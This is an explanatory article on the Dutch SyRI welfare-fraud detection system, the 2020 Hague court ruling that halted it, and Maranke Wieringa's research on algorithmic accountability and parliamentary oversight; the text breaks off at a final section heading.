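# Maranke Wieringa on the SyRI welfare-fraud case and algorithmic accountability

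## What was SyRI, and why did a court stop it?

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or SyRI) to link personal data from different public bodies and pick out people who might be committing fraud with benefits, allowances or taxes, or breaking labour law. A law authorised SyRI from 1 January 2014, and four municipalities took part in five projects under it. On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021) that the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty counted the case among the first anywhere in which a court had stopped a digital welfare technology on human rights grounds.

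Maranke Wieringa, then a researcher at Utrecht University, later used the case to study algorithmic accountability. The term covers how parliaments, courts, regulators and others get a government to explain and justify an algorithmic system, and what they can do if the explanation is inadequate.

### How a project worked

SyRI ran in separate projects, mostly aimed at particular neighbourhoods, rather than continuously over the whole population. To start a project, at least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment for an analysis. They had to state their aim, the data each of them would supply, and the risk model and indicators they wanted the ministry to apply. A risk model is a predetermined set of indicators, each a piece of information that makes some circumstance plausible. A national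 steering group advised the minister, who set a start date and announced it in the Government Gazette.

The participants then sent their files to a foundation called the Information Bureau (*Inlichtingenbureau*), which replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and kept the key in a separate file. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the data were still personal data, because whoever held the key could use the codes to identify people, although the government described the analysis as anonymous.

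Next the Bureau ran the coded files against the risk model by computer. Records that scored high enough became potential hits. The Bureau decoded those records and passed them to the ministry. It then had four weeks to destroy the project files it still held.

At the ministry, an analysis unit of the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate reviewed the decoded cases to set aside false positives, meaning chance hits that had an innocent explanation. The government acknowledged that any model with fixed indicators will produce some of these, in its note to the decree that set SyRI's rules (*Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI*, 2014, published in Staatsblad, the official bulletin of Dutch acts and decrees). For the people who remained, the unit issued risk indications, which the English translation of the judgment calls "risk reports".

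A risk indication meant that a person or company was worth investigating. It was not a finding of fraud, and an agency had to investigate before it could punish anyone. The agencies then had to tell the ministry how useful the indications had been, so that the analysts could adjust the model. Each indication stayed in a register for two years. People could ask whether they were in it, but nobody had to notify them, and the ministry could refuse to answer while an investigation was under way.

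### The data, and the case of the low water bill

SyRI could use 17 categories of data, lettered a to q in the decree. The court also counted 17, but Maranke Wieringa lists 16, omitting trade data, meaning data on what a company does. The other categories cover work, administrative fines and other measures, taxes, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, housing, identity, civic integration duties, compliance with the law, education funding, pensions, duties to seek a return to work, debts, benefits and subsidies, permits, and whether someone has health insurance. The list did not include medical data. A single project would use only some of the categories, but the public could not find out which ones.

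SyRI's housing data included utility company records, which covered water consumption. Such data had already featured in Dutch fraud control in 2005, when a project called Waterproof began comparing water companies' figures with the declared living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Vervloesem (2020) reports in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* that in the SyRI case, the state gave low water use as an example of a discrepancy that could lead to a risk indication.

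Suppose a man receives the benefit for a single person, which is higher than the rate for someone who shares a household, and his water meter barely moves. Perhaps he lives with a partner at another address and keeps his own flat on paper to get the higher benefit. But he may also be frugal, use rainwater or have a broken meter; the explanations are Vervloesem's. A computer that compares files cannot tell these cases apart. The analysts at the ministry might, if another file contained the answer, though it is hard to see which of the 17 categories would reveal a broken meter. If no file did, an innocent man would have to wait for an investigator to clear things up, and until then he would have a risk indication to his name without knowing it.

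Nobody outside the government can say how likely this was, because the state did not disclose how many points low water use earned or what else had to be true of the same person.

### What the state kept secret

The government usually described SyRI as comparing existing, factual data with the help of "a simple decision tree". Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list what stayed secret: the risk model used in actual projects, the algorithm that compared the data with it, and the ministry's method for examining the hits. The public saw only a few sample indicators, such as a sharp rise in someone's wealth within a year, or a person on benefits paying property tax on business premises.

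During the lawsuit, the state disclosed a little more about the model, which it said consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator added points to a case's total, and a case with a total below the cut-off did not become a potential hit. Less probable indicators added more points.

This sounds more like a scorecard than a decision tree, and the judgment includes no explanation of how the two descriptions fit together. The scoring rule is also questionable, because rarity alone does not make something a sign of fraud. Very low water use, for example, is unusual among honest people too. An indicator's value depends on how often it occurs with fraud compared with how often it occurs without it. The state maintained that the Inspectorate had validated its models and verified its indicators in practice, but it showed the judges no evidence of either.

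The state's reason for secrecy was that fraudsters would adapt. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, gave this reason in December 2018 in written answers to the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)*, 2018). Vervloesem is unpersuaded, arguing that many of the factors were already known or easy to guess, and that a cheat was unlikely to leave the tap running to look like a full-time resident. This is a good reply about water use, but a weaker one about the exact points and the cut-off, because publishing those could show someone with several irregularities which one to hide. Even so, fear of making the details public does not explain why the state gave the court no information to check its account.

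### Five projects, two finished

The law allowed agencies across the country to use SyRI, but they rarely used it, and only in districts the state labelled problem areas.

| Project | Announced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven (G.A.L.O.P. II) | 2015 | Finished |
| Rotterdam, Afrikaander neighbourhood | 2016 | Cancelled after a month, for lack of capacity |
| Capelle aan den IJssel | 2016 | Finished |
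| Rotterdam, Bloemhof and Hillesluis | 2018 | Cancelled by the mayor in July 2019, after local protests |
| Haarlem, Schalkwijk | 2018 | Cancelled in 2019, for lack of time |

Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, credits the lawsuit with pushing Rotterdam to stop. That may well be true of the second Rotterdam project, but the first ended two years before the lawsuit, and Haarlem gave a more mundane reason for stopping.

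The finished projects had little success either. The Eindhoven project team reported that poor data and trouble combining the files forced it to work around SyRI for half of the investigation, and that it did not use SyRI at all for the other half. According to the final report on Capelle, SyRI yielded no insight that the team had not already reached by other means, and nobody followed up any of its leads. Vervloesem cites 2019 research by the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that also found no new case of fraud detected through SyRI.

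No error rate is available for SyRI in Capelle. The press reported that investigators had examined 113 of SyRI's risk indications there and found no violation in 62, which would be a false-alarm rate of 55 per cent. When the MP Buitenweg asked about this, Van Ark confirmed the numbers but not the press's account of what they measured. The 113 files came not from SyRI but from a parallel investigation in which the agencies exchanged data under a different article of the same law. SyRI itself had produced 137 risk indications about individuals in Capelle, which led to 41 addresses for the project team. How the 137 indications became 41 addresses can't be reconstructed, because the ministry had by then destroyed the project data, as the decree required.

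In the same answers, Van Ark admitted that the Information Bureau had destroyed its source files and coded files late. It should have done so within four weeks of passing the potential hits to the Inspectorate. For Eindhoven and Capelle, the only projects that were completed, it was almost a year and a half late. Van Ark assured parliament that the files had stayed in a secure environment in the meantime.

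### The judgment

In March 2018 a group of civil society organisations and two well-known writers sued the state. Maranke Wieringa calls the group the Privacy Coalition. (One of the writers was the novelist Tommy Wieringa, who is not the researcher.) The trade union federation FNV joined them. The court did not admit the writers' claims, because they had not shown a concrete link between their lives and the data in SyRI. It is hard to see how they could have, since nobody had to tell people when SyRI processed their data. The court let four of the organisations proceed.

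Dutch judges may not test an Act of Parliament against the national constitution, but they may test it against human rights treaties. The court therefore decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. As Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) explain in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed over whether the state could justify the interference.

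In *ECLI NL RBDHA 2020 1878* (2020), The Hague District Court sided fully with the state on SyRI's aim. It called social security a pillar of Dutch society and agreed that the government should use new technology against fraud. It accepted the state's figures, which the claimants had not contested, of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI had not produced results, but the court held that Article 8 does not require a state to establish in advance that an instrument works. The poor results in Eindhoven and Capelle were therefore not among the court's reasons for ruling against SyRI.

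In considering how deeply SyRI intruded on private life, the judges rejected the claimants' argument that it searched data at random, because the decree contained a closed list of data categories. But the list was so broad that they found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" outside it. They also held that a risk indication had a significant effect on a person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed. The indication could stay in the register for two years, and the police and public prosecutors could obtain it on request. The claimants also argued that SyRI used deep learning, a technique in which software learns patterns from data by itself. The court assumed that it did not at that time, but noted that the law allowed it.

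That left necessity, and here the state lost. The court asked whether the law struck a "fair balance" between the fight against fraud and the invasion of private life. Several legal terms do the work in this part of the judgment:

- **Proportionality** means that the harm to the people whose data the state processes must not be excessive in relation to the purpose.
- **Subsidiarity** means that the state could not reasonably achieve the purpose in a way less harmful to those people. (In European Union politics the word has another sense, that of leaving decisions to the lowest suitable level of government.)
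- **Purpose limitation** means that an organisation may collect personal data only for specific, stated and lawful purposes, and may not go on to use them in ways that conflict with those purposes.

The principles of purpose limitation, transparency and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary) come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The court read these principles into Article 8 and did not rule on whether SyRI broke particular provisions of the GDPR.

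The court gave the most weight to the lack of transparency. Citizens could not learn from the law which facts could count as signs of risk, how the model worked or how the Inspectorate had tested it. The state had not shown the judges the model either, so they could not verify even the claim about the simple decision tree. According to the court, people with a risk indication could hardly defend themselves against it, and people without one could not know whether the state had processed their data on proper grounds.

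The court held that nobody could conclude that the intrusion was proportionate without insight into the risk model, or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. The state might therefore have kept the model secret if someone independent had been able to check the system on the public's behalf, but nobody was. Each agency judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no outside body reviewed the linked data as a whole before a project began. The steering group could only advise, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The Inspectorate could take part in a project and also select the people to flag in it. The law gave the Data Protection Authority, the Dutch privacy regulator, only general supervision after the event. The state had assessed the privacy risks once, when it drafted the legislation, and not for each project.

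The court found SyRI's purpose specific enough to satisfy the requirement of purpose limitation, but it objected to the combination of so much data with so little independent review.

The court's ruling on discrimination was narrower than its reputation suggests. The court never found that SyRI discriminated, but it counted against the state that nobody could rule this out. The claimants argued that if the state searched only in poor districts, it would find irregularities only there, which would confirm those districts' bad name and stigmatise everyone who lived in them. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in such districts, but the court replied that this was not necessarily unlawful in itself. It did see a real risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for example against people with a low income or an immigrant background. Because the indicators and the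 model were secret, the court could not tell whether the state had done enough to neutralise that risk. Analysts checked the results for false positives, but this did not reassure the court because the way they made their final selection was also secret.

The court ruled that the section of the Act that provided for SyRI and the chapter of the decree that set out its details had no binding effect. Formally, this applied only to the organisations that had sued and the people whose interests they represent, but Privacy First, one of the claimants, represents all citizens of the Netherlands. The ruling removed the minister's legal basis for running the system. Vervloesem writes that the court ordered an immediate halt; strictly speaking it did not, but the effect in practice was the same.

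The Hague District Court rejected some of the claimants' demands. It refused to make the state disclose the risk models from Eindhoven and Capelle, pointing to a separate administrative procedure for that, and it refused to order the destruction of all data collected for SyRI. It left in place the agencies' general power to exchange data against fraud, which was used for the 113 files in Capelle, and stated that using risk profiles for inspections does not in itself violate Article 8. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius judge the ruling's immediate effects to be limited, since so much of the reasoning depends on the circumstances of this one system. The government did not appeal, so the ruling became final.

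## How does Wieringa study accountability for an algorithm?

Maranke Wieringa's *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023) studies the SyRI case using a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. A court stopped SyRI, but parliament, regulators, journalists and campaigners were also able to question the government about it. Wieringa needed a definition that fit all of these bodies in order to compare them.

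### An actor and a forum

For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Either can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can also be the general public. When state secretary Tamara van Ark answered an MP's questions about the 113 files in Capelle, for example, she was the actor and the House of Representatives was the forum.

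Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* that other scholars define accountability differently. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg is one critic of Bovens. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Bovens requires the actor to keep the forum regularly informed, whereas Lindberg lets the forum demand an account at any time. The duty to inform matters a good deal for a secret system, because a parliament that knows nothing about a risk model will not know what to ask.

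More seriously, a relationship between two parties may leave out the people the system affects. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, alongside a system's developers or operators and its regulators. Under SyRI, the ministry could in principle have answered every question from parliament while people with a risk indication never learned that they had one. Wieringa does count citizens and civil society as a forum, but people who do not know about a risk indication can hardly ask the ministry to justify it. The third party therefore seems a useful addition.

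### A review of 242 articles, or of 61

Bovens was not writing about algorithms, and accountability had no settled meaning in computer science. Poechhacker and Kacianka cite an earlier finding that most attempts to build accountability into software either left the term undefined or relied on a loose dictionary definition. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, tried to define the term by reviewing English-language research from 2008 to 2018.

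Searching only for "algorithmic accountability" would have missed much of this research, because the phrase was new and many authors had used other terms for the subject. Wieringa (2019), in *Doing a systematic review/meta analysis on fuzzy phenomena*, compares this to looking for material on World War I without searching for "the Great War". Wieringa began with 27 articles already known to be relevant, mapped which of their keywords occurred together, and built a search from the most closely connected ones. The articles from that search supplied keywords for a final search in November 2018, which returned 5,618 titles in one database and 16,188 in another. Wieringa screened them by hand and kept 242.

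The review was narrower than the number 242 makes it sound. Wieringa chose 93 "core articles" based on their titles and abstracts, but an appendix to *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* shows that the final analysis included only 61 of them. Most of the others turned out not to be original research or not to be about algorithmic accountability.

Wieringa also checked whether the search found the 27 articles it had started from. It missed three that were in the databases, and four more were not yet in either database. This is a lenient test, since the first keywords came from those same articles. Legal articles often have no keywords, so law influenced the search terms less than other fields did.

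Wieringa sorted the material by five elements of Bovens's definition:

- **The actor.** The people who order a system, build it and use it may all be different, and some may work for an outside company.
- **The forum.** A judge, an auditor and a citizen need different explanations of the same system.
- **The relationship.** It runs from information through discussion to consequences, and each stage can be strong or weak independently of the others. A forum may receive a great deal of information and barely discuss it.
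- **The account.** An actor can give it before a system goes into use (*ex ante*), during development or afterwards (*ex post*). Wieringa wants it to cover the whole life of the system.
- **The consequences.** These depend on how much power the forum has over the actor.

The review defines algorithmic accountability as a "networked account" of a system through the stages of its life. Several actors must explain and justify their design or use of the system, their decisions about it, and the effects that followed. They may answer to different forums, for part of the system or all of it. Those forums must be able to ask questions and pass judgment, after which one or more actors may face consequences.

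The word "networked" matters in this definition because a full account of a SyRI project would have needed the participating agencies, the Information Bureau, the Inspectorate and the minister, each of which handled a different part of it. Wieringa warns that an account can be too detailed or too thin, but offers no way to tell how much detail is enough.

The review has been influential nonetheless. *Designing Accountable Systems* credits it with popularizing Bovens's definition in computer science, and *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about AI systems, still uses Bovens's model and cites Wieringa for it.

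### More than the code

Wieringa treats an algorithm as a sociotechnical system: the computer's instructions together with the people, rules and working habits around them. In one example from the review, Rotterdam used a simple program to check whether people were keeping to their repayment arrangements, and if an instalment was one cent off, the arrangement ended automatically. Anyone can understand that rule without knowing whether a city ought to treat people who owe money this way, or who decided that it should. Wieringa adds that left-leaning parties joined the city's governing coalition in 2018. Civil servants can adapt their work to a change like that, but a program keeps applying the old rule until somebody rewrites it.

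This is also why Wieringa distinguishes accountability from transparency. Wieringa describes transparency as "see for yourself how it works" and accountability as "let me tell you how it works, and why".

The review also describes a municipality of about 100,000 people in the east of the Netherlands that was testing an outside company's fraud detection system. The staff did not know how the system weighted its factors, so they decided to treat its results as no more than anonymous tips. A less cautious town could have used the same software to decide whose benefits to investigate first, and the people it picked out would have had much more to fear.

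Wieringa borrows the anthropologist Nick Seaver's idea that an algorithm is "multiple", meaning that people in different positions use and understand it differently, so in practice it becomes a different thing for each of them. The state saw SyRI as a technical aid for work it was already doing, while opponents thought it undermined the presumption of innocence. The two sides could have disagreed about this even if they had agreed on every detail of the scoring.

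The idea can be taken too far. Some questions about an algorithm have one correct answer, and a forum needs to get that answer. For example, SyRI gave a particular number of points for low water use, regardless of how people saw the system.

### Five types of accountability

For the SyRI study, Wieringa distinguished five types of accountability according to the kind of forum involved. ("Mediatized" accountability is accountability through the press and broadcasters.)

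| Type | Formal? | Public? | Central function | Direction of power | Examples of forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Yes | Partly | Constitutional | Diagonal | Data Protection Authority, ombudsmen |
| Political | Yes | Yes | Democratic | Vertical | House of Representatives, Senate, city councils |
| Social | No | Yes | Democratic | Horizontal | Civil society |
| Judicial | Yes | Yes | Constitutional | Vertical | Courts |
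| Mediatized | No | Yes | Democratic | Horizontal | Mass media |

Formal accountability rests on rules and procedures that the state sets and enforces. Informal accountability relies on shared norms, and on rewards and punishments such as a better or worse reputation. "Public" means open to everyone, even if nobody notices. For example, a parliament can pass a law in open session without any newspaper mentioning it.

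The direction of power describes what the forum can do to the actor. In a vertical relationship, the forum has formal power over the actor, as a court does when it declares a law non-binding. In a horizontal relationship, the forum has no formal power, so a minister can refuse to speak to a newspaper without breaking a rule. The actor answers out of moral obligation, or perhaps for fear of looking bad.

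Diagonal power lies in between. An ombudsman or auditor has little or no formal power over a ministry, but its official position makes it harder to ignore than a newspaper. The label only roughly fits the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, the administrative forums in the SyRI case. Wieringa lists a penalty for non-compliance, later repealed, among the results of administrative accountability, and a forum that can impose penalties has some formal power.

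The functions are reasons for wanting accountability, and Wieringa takes them from the scholars Willems and Van Dooren. The constitutional function is to prevent abuse of power, the democratic function is to represent citizens, and the performance function is to examine what government achieves. For SyRI, one could translate these into asking whether the system violates people's rights, whether citizens want it, and whether it catches fraud.

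Wieringa lists performance as a secondary function of all five types of forum and the central function of none. This may be a weakness in the arrangement as well as a feature of the table, because a system can perform poorly for years if every forum assumes that another is mainly responsible for checking its results. The court, for example, did not require the state to show that SyRI worked.

The 2020 review had a slightly different list of five. The SyRI study drops professional accountability, in which specialists answer to their peers, and adds a separate type for the media, which played a large part in the case. The table therefore has no place for anything the analysts at the Inspectorate may have had to explain to one another.

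### Three kinds of question

Wieringa argues that accountability procedures may be much the same for a nuclear power plant and a fraud detection algorithm, but that the questions will be very different. Wieringa divides questions about an algorithm into three kinds. Decision-making questions are about why a government wants the system, why it has this design, and which public values guided the choice. Functionality questions are about how the system works and how its makers built and tested it. Deployment questions are about how, where and for what purpose people use it.

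SyRI's cut-off score can illustrate these questions, though Wieringa does not use this example. A decision-making question would be how many innocent people the state may put under suspicion for each fraudster it finds. A functionality question would be how the Inspectorate chose the cut-off, and whether it had tested the effects of a higher or lower one. A deployment question would be why the state applied the cut-off to residents of Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam rather than those of a richer district.

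The example also shows that the kinds overlap. Lowering the cut-off would flag more people, both guilty and innocent, so whoever sets it makes a value judgment as well as a technical one. A parliament that leaves functionality to the engineers therefore also leaves them part of the decision-making.

The three kinds of question may be less specific to algorithms than Wieringa suggests. People can also ask why a country needs a nuclear power plant, how it works and where it will stand. Algorithms differ in the particular questions within each kind, such as how a risk model was validated or how many false positives it produces. The division is still a useful checklist for finding which kind of question a forum neglected to ask.

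### Scavenging for evidence

Ideally, a researcher would watch officials build the system, use it and answer for it. The philosopher and anthropologist Annemarie Mol did something like this in a hospital, observing how different departments dealt with the same disease, atherosclerosis. Wieringa could not observe SyRI this way, because it was secret and the government was in the middle of a lawsuit over it.

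Wieringa instead used "scavenging", a method that ethnographers have used to study closed communities such as nuclear physicists. The researcher collects any available material, whatever its source or form, and pieces together what happened. For SyRI, this produced 146 items. The largest group, 65, came from the Privacy Coalition's freedom of information request. The rest were 43 media items, 14 political documents such as MPs' questions and the answers to them, 8 reports by the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, 6 official announcements that SyRI would be used, 5 items on the court case, and 5 seminars or similar events. Wieringa attended the court hearing in person and took notes there and at seminars.

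Wieringa used this material to reconstruct a timeline and write a "biography" of SyRI, then identified the actor, the forum, the type of accountability, the account, its function and the consequences in each relationship. Finally, Wieringa interpreted the results by dividing the history into an institutional phase (about 2012 to 2016) and a public phase (about 2017 to 2020), and working out which kinds of question each forum focused on. This interpretation calls for judgment, and Wieringa does not report that a second reader checked it.

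The method suits questions about who challenged whom, in what order, on what grounds and with what result, since official reports, parliamentary answers and court papers record these things. It is much weaker on what happened inside the government. The freedom of information request covered 113 documents (the match with the 113 files in Capelle is a coincidence). The ministry released 64 of them, but only 12 in full, and some of the others were redacted to little more than a title. It withheld 13 to protect civil servants' internal deliberations. If an official objected to SyRI in one of those 13, Wieringa would have had no way of knowing.

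Motives are also hard to recover. To explain why parliament passed the SyRI law without debate in 2013, Wieringa relied largely on an October 2019 newspaper article in which politicians looked back on the decision. Nothing in the collection could show whether SyRI's model was accurate or discriminatory.

The sources may also be skewed towards the Privacy Coalition, which requested the largest group of documents and whose members spoke at seminars and appeared in the media items. They include the state's court pleadings and answers to MPs, but the state said as little as it could about the system itself. Wieringa left social media out of the analysis, having only anecdotal material on them.

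Scavenging also works best on a system that someone has already challenged. The 65 items from the information request were available only because the Coalition had asked for them, and the court papers existed only because it had sued. Without such a challenge, a researcher will find far less to collect and may not even learn that a government's algorithm exists.

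## Why did early checks fail, and what changed after 2016?

SyRI was the third Dutch system of its kind, and the Data Protection Authority had criticised both predecessors. When the government drafted a law to authorise SyRI, the Authority objected again, and so did the Council of State, which advises the government on proposed laws. Parliament passed the law without a debate. For the next three years, hardly anyone outside these institutions paid attention to SyRI.

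### Waterproof and Black Box

SyRI's first predecessor, Waterproof, used water companies' figures. In a 2008 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government presented water use as a new source for detecting fraud about where people live. Wieringa reports that the Data Protection Authority investigated the project and criticised it for failing to anonymise the data.

The next project, Black Box, ran from 2008 to 2014. SIOD, the social affairs ministry's investigation service, developed risk profiles under this name to support joint inspection teams. The regulator examined this project too and found that it had no legal basis.

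Wieringa says these criticisms prompted the government to redevelop the system as SyRI. They led to two improvements. SyRI replaced names with codes before the analysis, and the government asked parliament for a law. But neither change required the government to link less data or tell people more about it. The regulator's objection to Black Box mainly meant that parliament now had to decide whether it wanted such a system, and much depended on how seriously it took that decision.

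### Warnings about the bill

In 2012 the Data Protection Authority advised against the bill. It found the plan disproportionate and its purpose too loosely defined, and thought the government had not shown that it needed such an intrusive method. It also wanted the government to inform people who were put on a list of potential risks.

When the Council of State gave its advice on 14 December 2012, the system was called SARI, and the A stood for "anonymous". The government dropped the word after the Council's comments, conceding that the name did not fit how the system worked.

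The Council called the bill's purpose broad and vague. The bill targeted "misuse" of social security and several other schemes without making clear whether misuse had to be intentional, and it extended to "related abuses", which could mean almost anything. The Council also criticised the rule that the minister could report anyone with an "increased risk" of misuse. It pointed out that a person may have two characteristics that go with a higher statistical chance of fraud and still be unlikely to commit any. For example, if one in a hundred people on benefits commits fraud and a pair of characteristics triples that risk, 97 of every hundred people with both characteristics would still be innocent.

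The government conceded some of this in its replies, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Advies Raad van State en nader rapport* (2013). It replaced "misuse" with "unlawful use" of public money and services, deleted "related abuses", and added examples of an increased risk to the explanatory notes. But it kept the criterion itself and defended a broad purpose by arguing that the agencies in each project would set a narrower one. The Council had already answered that argument in its advice, saying that checks in individual cases are useful but do not release lawmakers from their duty to define the government's powers as concretely as possible.

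### A law passed without debate

Members of the House had this advice when they considered the bill, and they gave it some attention. In April 2013 four parties put written questions to the government, collected in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2013). The conservative-liberal VVD asked whether it was right to report every case of extreme water or energy use, since someone might be working abroad. Labour, the Socialists and the Christian Democrats asked whether the amended bill had satisfied the Data Protection Authority.

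Other questions pointed the opposite way. The VVD, for example, asked why agencies would not have to follow up every risk indication. No party asked how the risk model would work or who would test it, and none took up the Council's warning about "increased risk".

The government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (June 2013) included a result that deserved more attention. In 2012 municipalities in the province of Gelderland had commissioned the Waterproof 3 pilot, partly to improve the analysis of extreme water use. The Inspectorate analysed about 15,000 cases and passed 91 leads to the municipalities. In 81 of these, the municipality already knew about the fraud or there was an innocent explanation, such as a stay in an institution. Five revealed new fraud, and investigators were still working on the other five.

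At best, about one lead in nine would expose a previously unknown fraud, even after analysts had sifted the data. The pilot does not give an error rate for SyRI, because it was small and tested only one indicator, and the government did not say how many of the 81 were known frauds. But the Inspectorate was using the results to improve SyRI's indicators, and the House could have asked what they implied for the whole system.

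The government also assured the House that the bill guaranteed proportionality, because the agencies would have to consider before each project which data and indicators they needed. A later decree would describe how they would do this, so the House was relying on a safeguard whose details the government had not yet written.

On 12 September 2013 the House adopted the bill without debate or a vote, together with an unrelated bill on financial conglomerates (Tweede Kamer, *Hamerstukken*, 2013). The Dutch call such a bill a *hamerstuk*, or "hammer piece", because the chair passes it with a tap of the gavel. The Senate's social affairs committee reported in a single sentence that the bill gave it no cause for comment (Eerste Kamer, *Eindverslag van de vaste commissie voor Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2013). The committee's 26 members came from twelve parties, including D66 and GroenLinks,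 whose MPs later led the criticism of SyRI. The full Senate passed the bill on 1 October, also as a hammer piece.

### The decree of 2014

Parliament passed this Act, but the government itself issued the decree that set out SyRI's details, on 1 September 2014. In the paper, Wieringa tends to merge the two and at one point describes the decree as passing through both chambers.

When the House adopted the SyRI bill, it had one negative opinion from the Data Protection Authority and one from the Council of State. Those should have been enough to prompt a debate, but some of the most pointed criticism came only after parliament had approved the bill. Wieringa writes that the Authority had criticised the proposal twice before the House let it through, but the second opinion Wieringa cites dates from February 2014 and concerns the draft decree.

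In its 2014 opinion, the regulator found that the government still hadn't shown SyRI to be the least intrusive option, because the government had compared situations that were not alike. In May the Council of State considered the draft's 17 categories of data. The list was supposed to limit what SyRI could use, but the Council could hardly think of any personal data the list excluded. It suspected that the real aim was to leave the government as much room as possible.

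The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, answered in August, and the Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (2014) contains the exchange. He accepted several improvements. For example, the decree would state that SyRI could use health insurance data only to see whether someone was insured. He refused to shorten the list, because projects might have different themes and he did not want to rule out any data in advance. He also refused to notify the subjects of risk indications, saying that this would take disproportionate effort and might reveal the government's methods.

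The government had told parliament that the Act gave no basis for using special categories of data, such as data on health and criminal matters, in SyRI. When the Council of State pointed out the error, Asscher admitted that the statement was not entirely correct. The exchange appeared on 22 September 2014, a year after the House had adopted the bill and three weeks after the government had issued the decree.

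### Explaining parliament's silence

Wieringa offers three possible explanations. Politicians may not have known enough about data-driven government to see where it could lead. They may have been unable to recognise the warning signs. Or they may have thought the need for SyRI so obvious that they saw nothing to debate. Wieringa does not choose between these explanations, but notes that politicians at the time saw such systems as administrative tools rather than political matters.

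The written questions count against the second explanation, at least for the House, since three parties referred to the regulator's objections. The third explanation has more support. In its 2013 explanatory memorandum to the House, the government called benefit fraud theft of the community's money and an attack on solidarity. The 2019 newspaper article in which politicians looked back on the decision had a headline about a mood of "tough, tougher, toughest". In that climate, an MP who asked for a debate about the rights of people under suspicion could expect little approval.

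Kathalijne Buitenweg, a former GroenLinks MP, gave a similar explanation in a speech to trainee and practising government lawyers. In *Waarom opkomen voor privacy moed vergt*, Buitenweg (2021) said that SyRI had seemed "so practical, and so logical" because anyone would want to fight fraud as hard as possible. She added that politicians had long left digital technology to IT specialists, which also supports Wieringa's first explanation. Buitenweg entered the House only in 2017, so she was not explaining a decision of her own. She slightly overstated the case when she said that nobody had discussed the consequences for privacy, since several parties had raised privacy in writing but did not pursue it.

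### The document request

The public phase began when the Privacy Coalition used the freedom of information law to ask the ministry for documents about SyRI. Wieringa dates the request to the end of 2016 in one place and to 2017 in another.

The ministry withheld 49 of the 113 documents in the request, but only 24 of them to protect internal deliberations, operations, personal opinions or personal information. Of the rest, 19 were about something else and six were already public or became public in other documents.

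According to Wieringa, the ministry withheld the audit reports and the privacy impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a plan's risks to people's privacy. Without them, the Coalition could not judge whether SyRI was proportionate. Its request allowed it to ask for existing papers but not to demand an explanation, and it decided to go to court.

### Writers, a union and a UN rapporteur

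The Coalition sued the state in March 2018. One of its lawyers said the main purpose was to start a public debate and "make an impact", more than to get a verdict. Lawyers call this strategic litigation, which means bringing a case to achieve something beyond the dispute itself.

Two well-known writers, Maxim Februari and Tommy Wieringa, were among the plaintiffs. Maranke Wieringa explains that the Coalition recruited them mainly because they could appear on programmes such as *De Wereld Draait Door*, a prime-time talk show. Februari told Amnesty International that the organisers had asked them to join as individual citizens, an idea that came from the human rights lawyer Channa Samkalden, Tommy Wieringa's wife. The state's lawyer objected that SyRI analysed groups rather than individuals, and the court did not admit the writers' claims.

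Hendrickx and Wisman (2020) recount in *The SyRI Victory* that the trade union federation FNV learned of the case through the publicity campaign and a plaintiff's appearance on a popular talk show. It joined in July 2018, which gave the lawyers an extra round of written argument that they used to strengthen their case under the GDPR. More importantly, the FNV had active members and volunteers in Rotterdam, where a SyRI project was under way in Bloemhof and Hillesluis, whereas the Coalition had little contact with the people living under the system.

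Together they handed out leaflets, put up posters and held a neighbourhood meeting. In June 2019 residents protested, and the newspaper *Trouw* ran a headline in which they compared their treatment to the German occupation. The city council had been discussing SyRI on and off since March, and in July the mayor cancelled the project. Hendrickx and Wisman, who both worked for organisations in the Coalition, call this the first battle won. They had an obvious interest in describing it that way, but Maranke Wieringa also reports that people informally cited media and public pressure among the reasons for the cancellation.

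The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, heard about SyRI in February 2019 at a strategy meeting of the Digital Freedom Fund, which helped to pay for the case. Days before the hearing in October, he sent the court an *amicus curiae* brief, a submission from someone not party to the case, supporting many of the Coalition's points. Although Alston could not compel the Dutch government to act, his office gave the arguments an authority that campaigners could not, and the brief brought another wave of news coverage.

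By then some of the press was criticizing SyRI as well as reporting on it. A few days after the hearing, an editorial in *NRC* argued that the state should stop using the system until it had better safeguards.

### Parliament asks again

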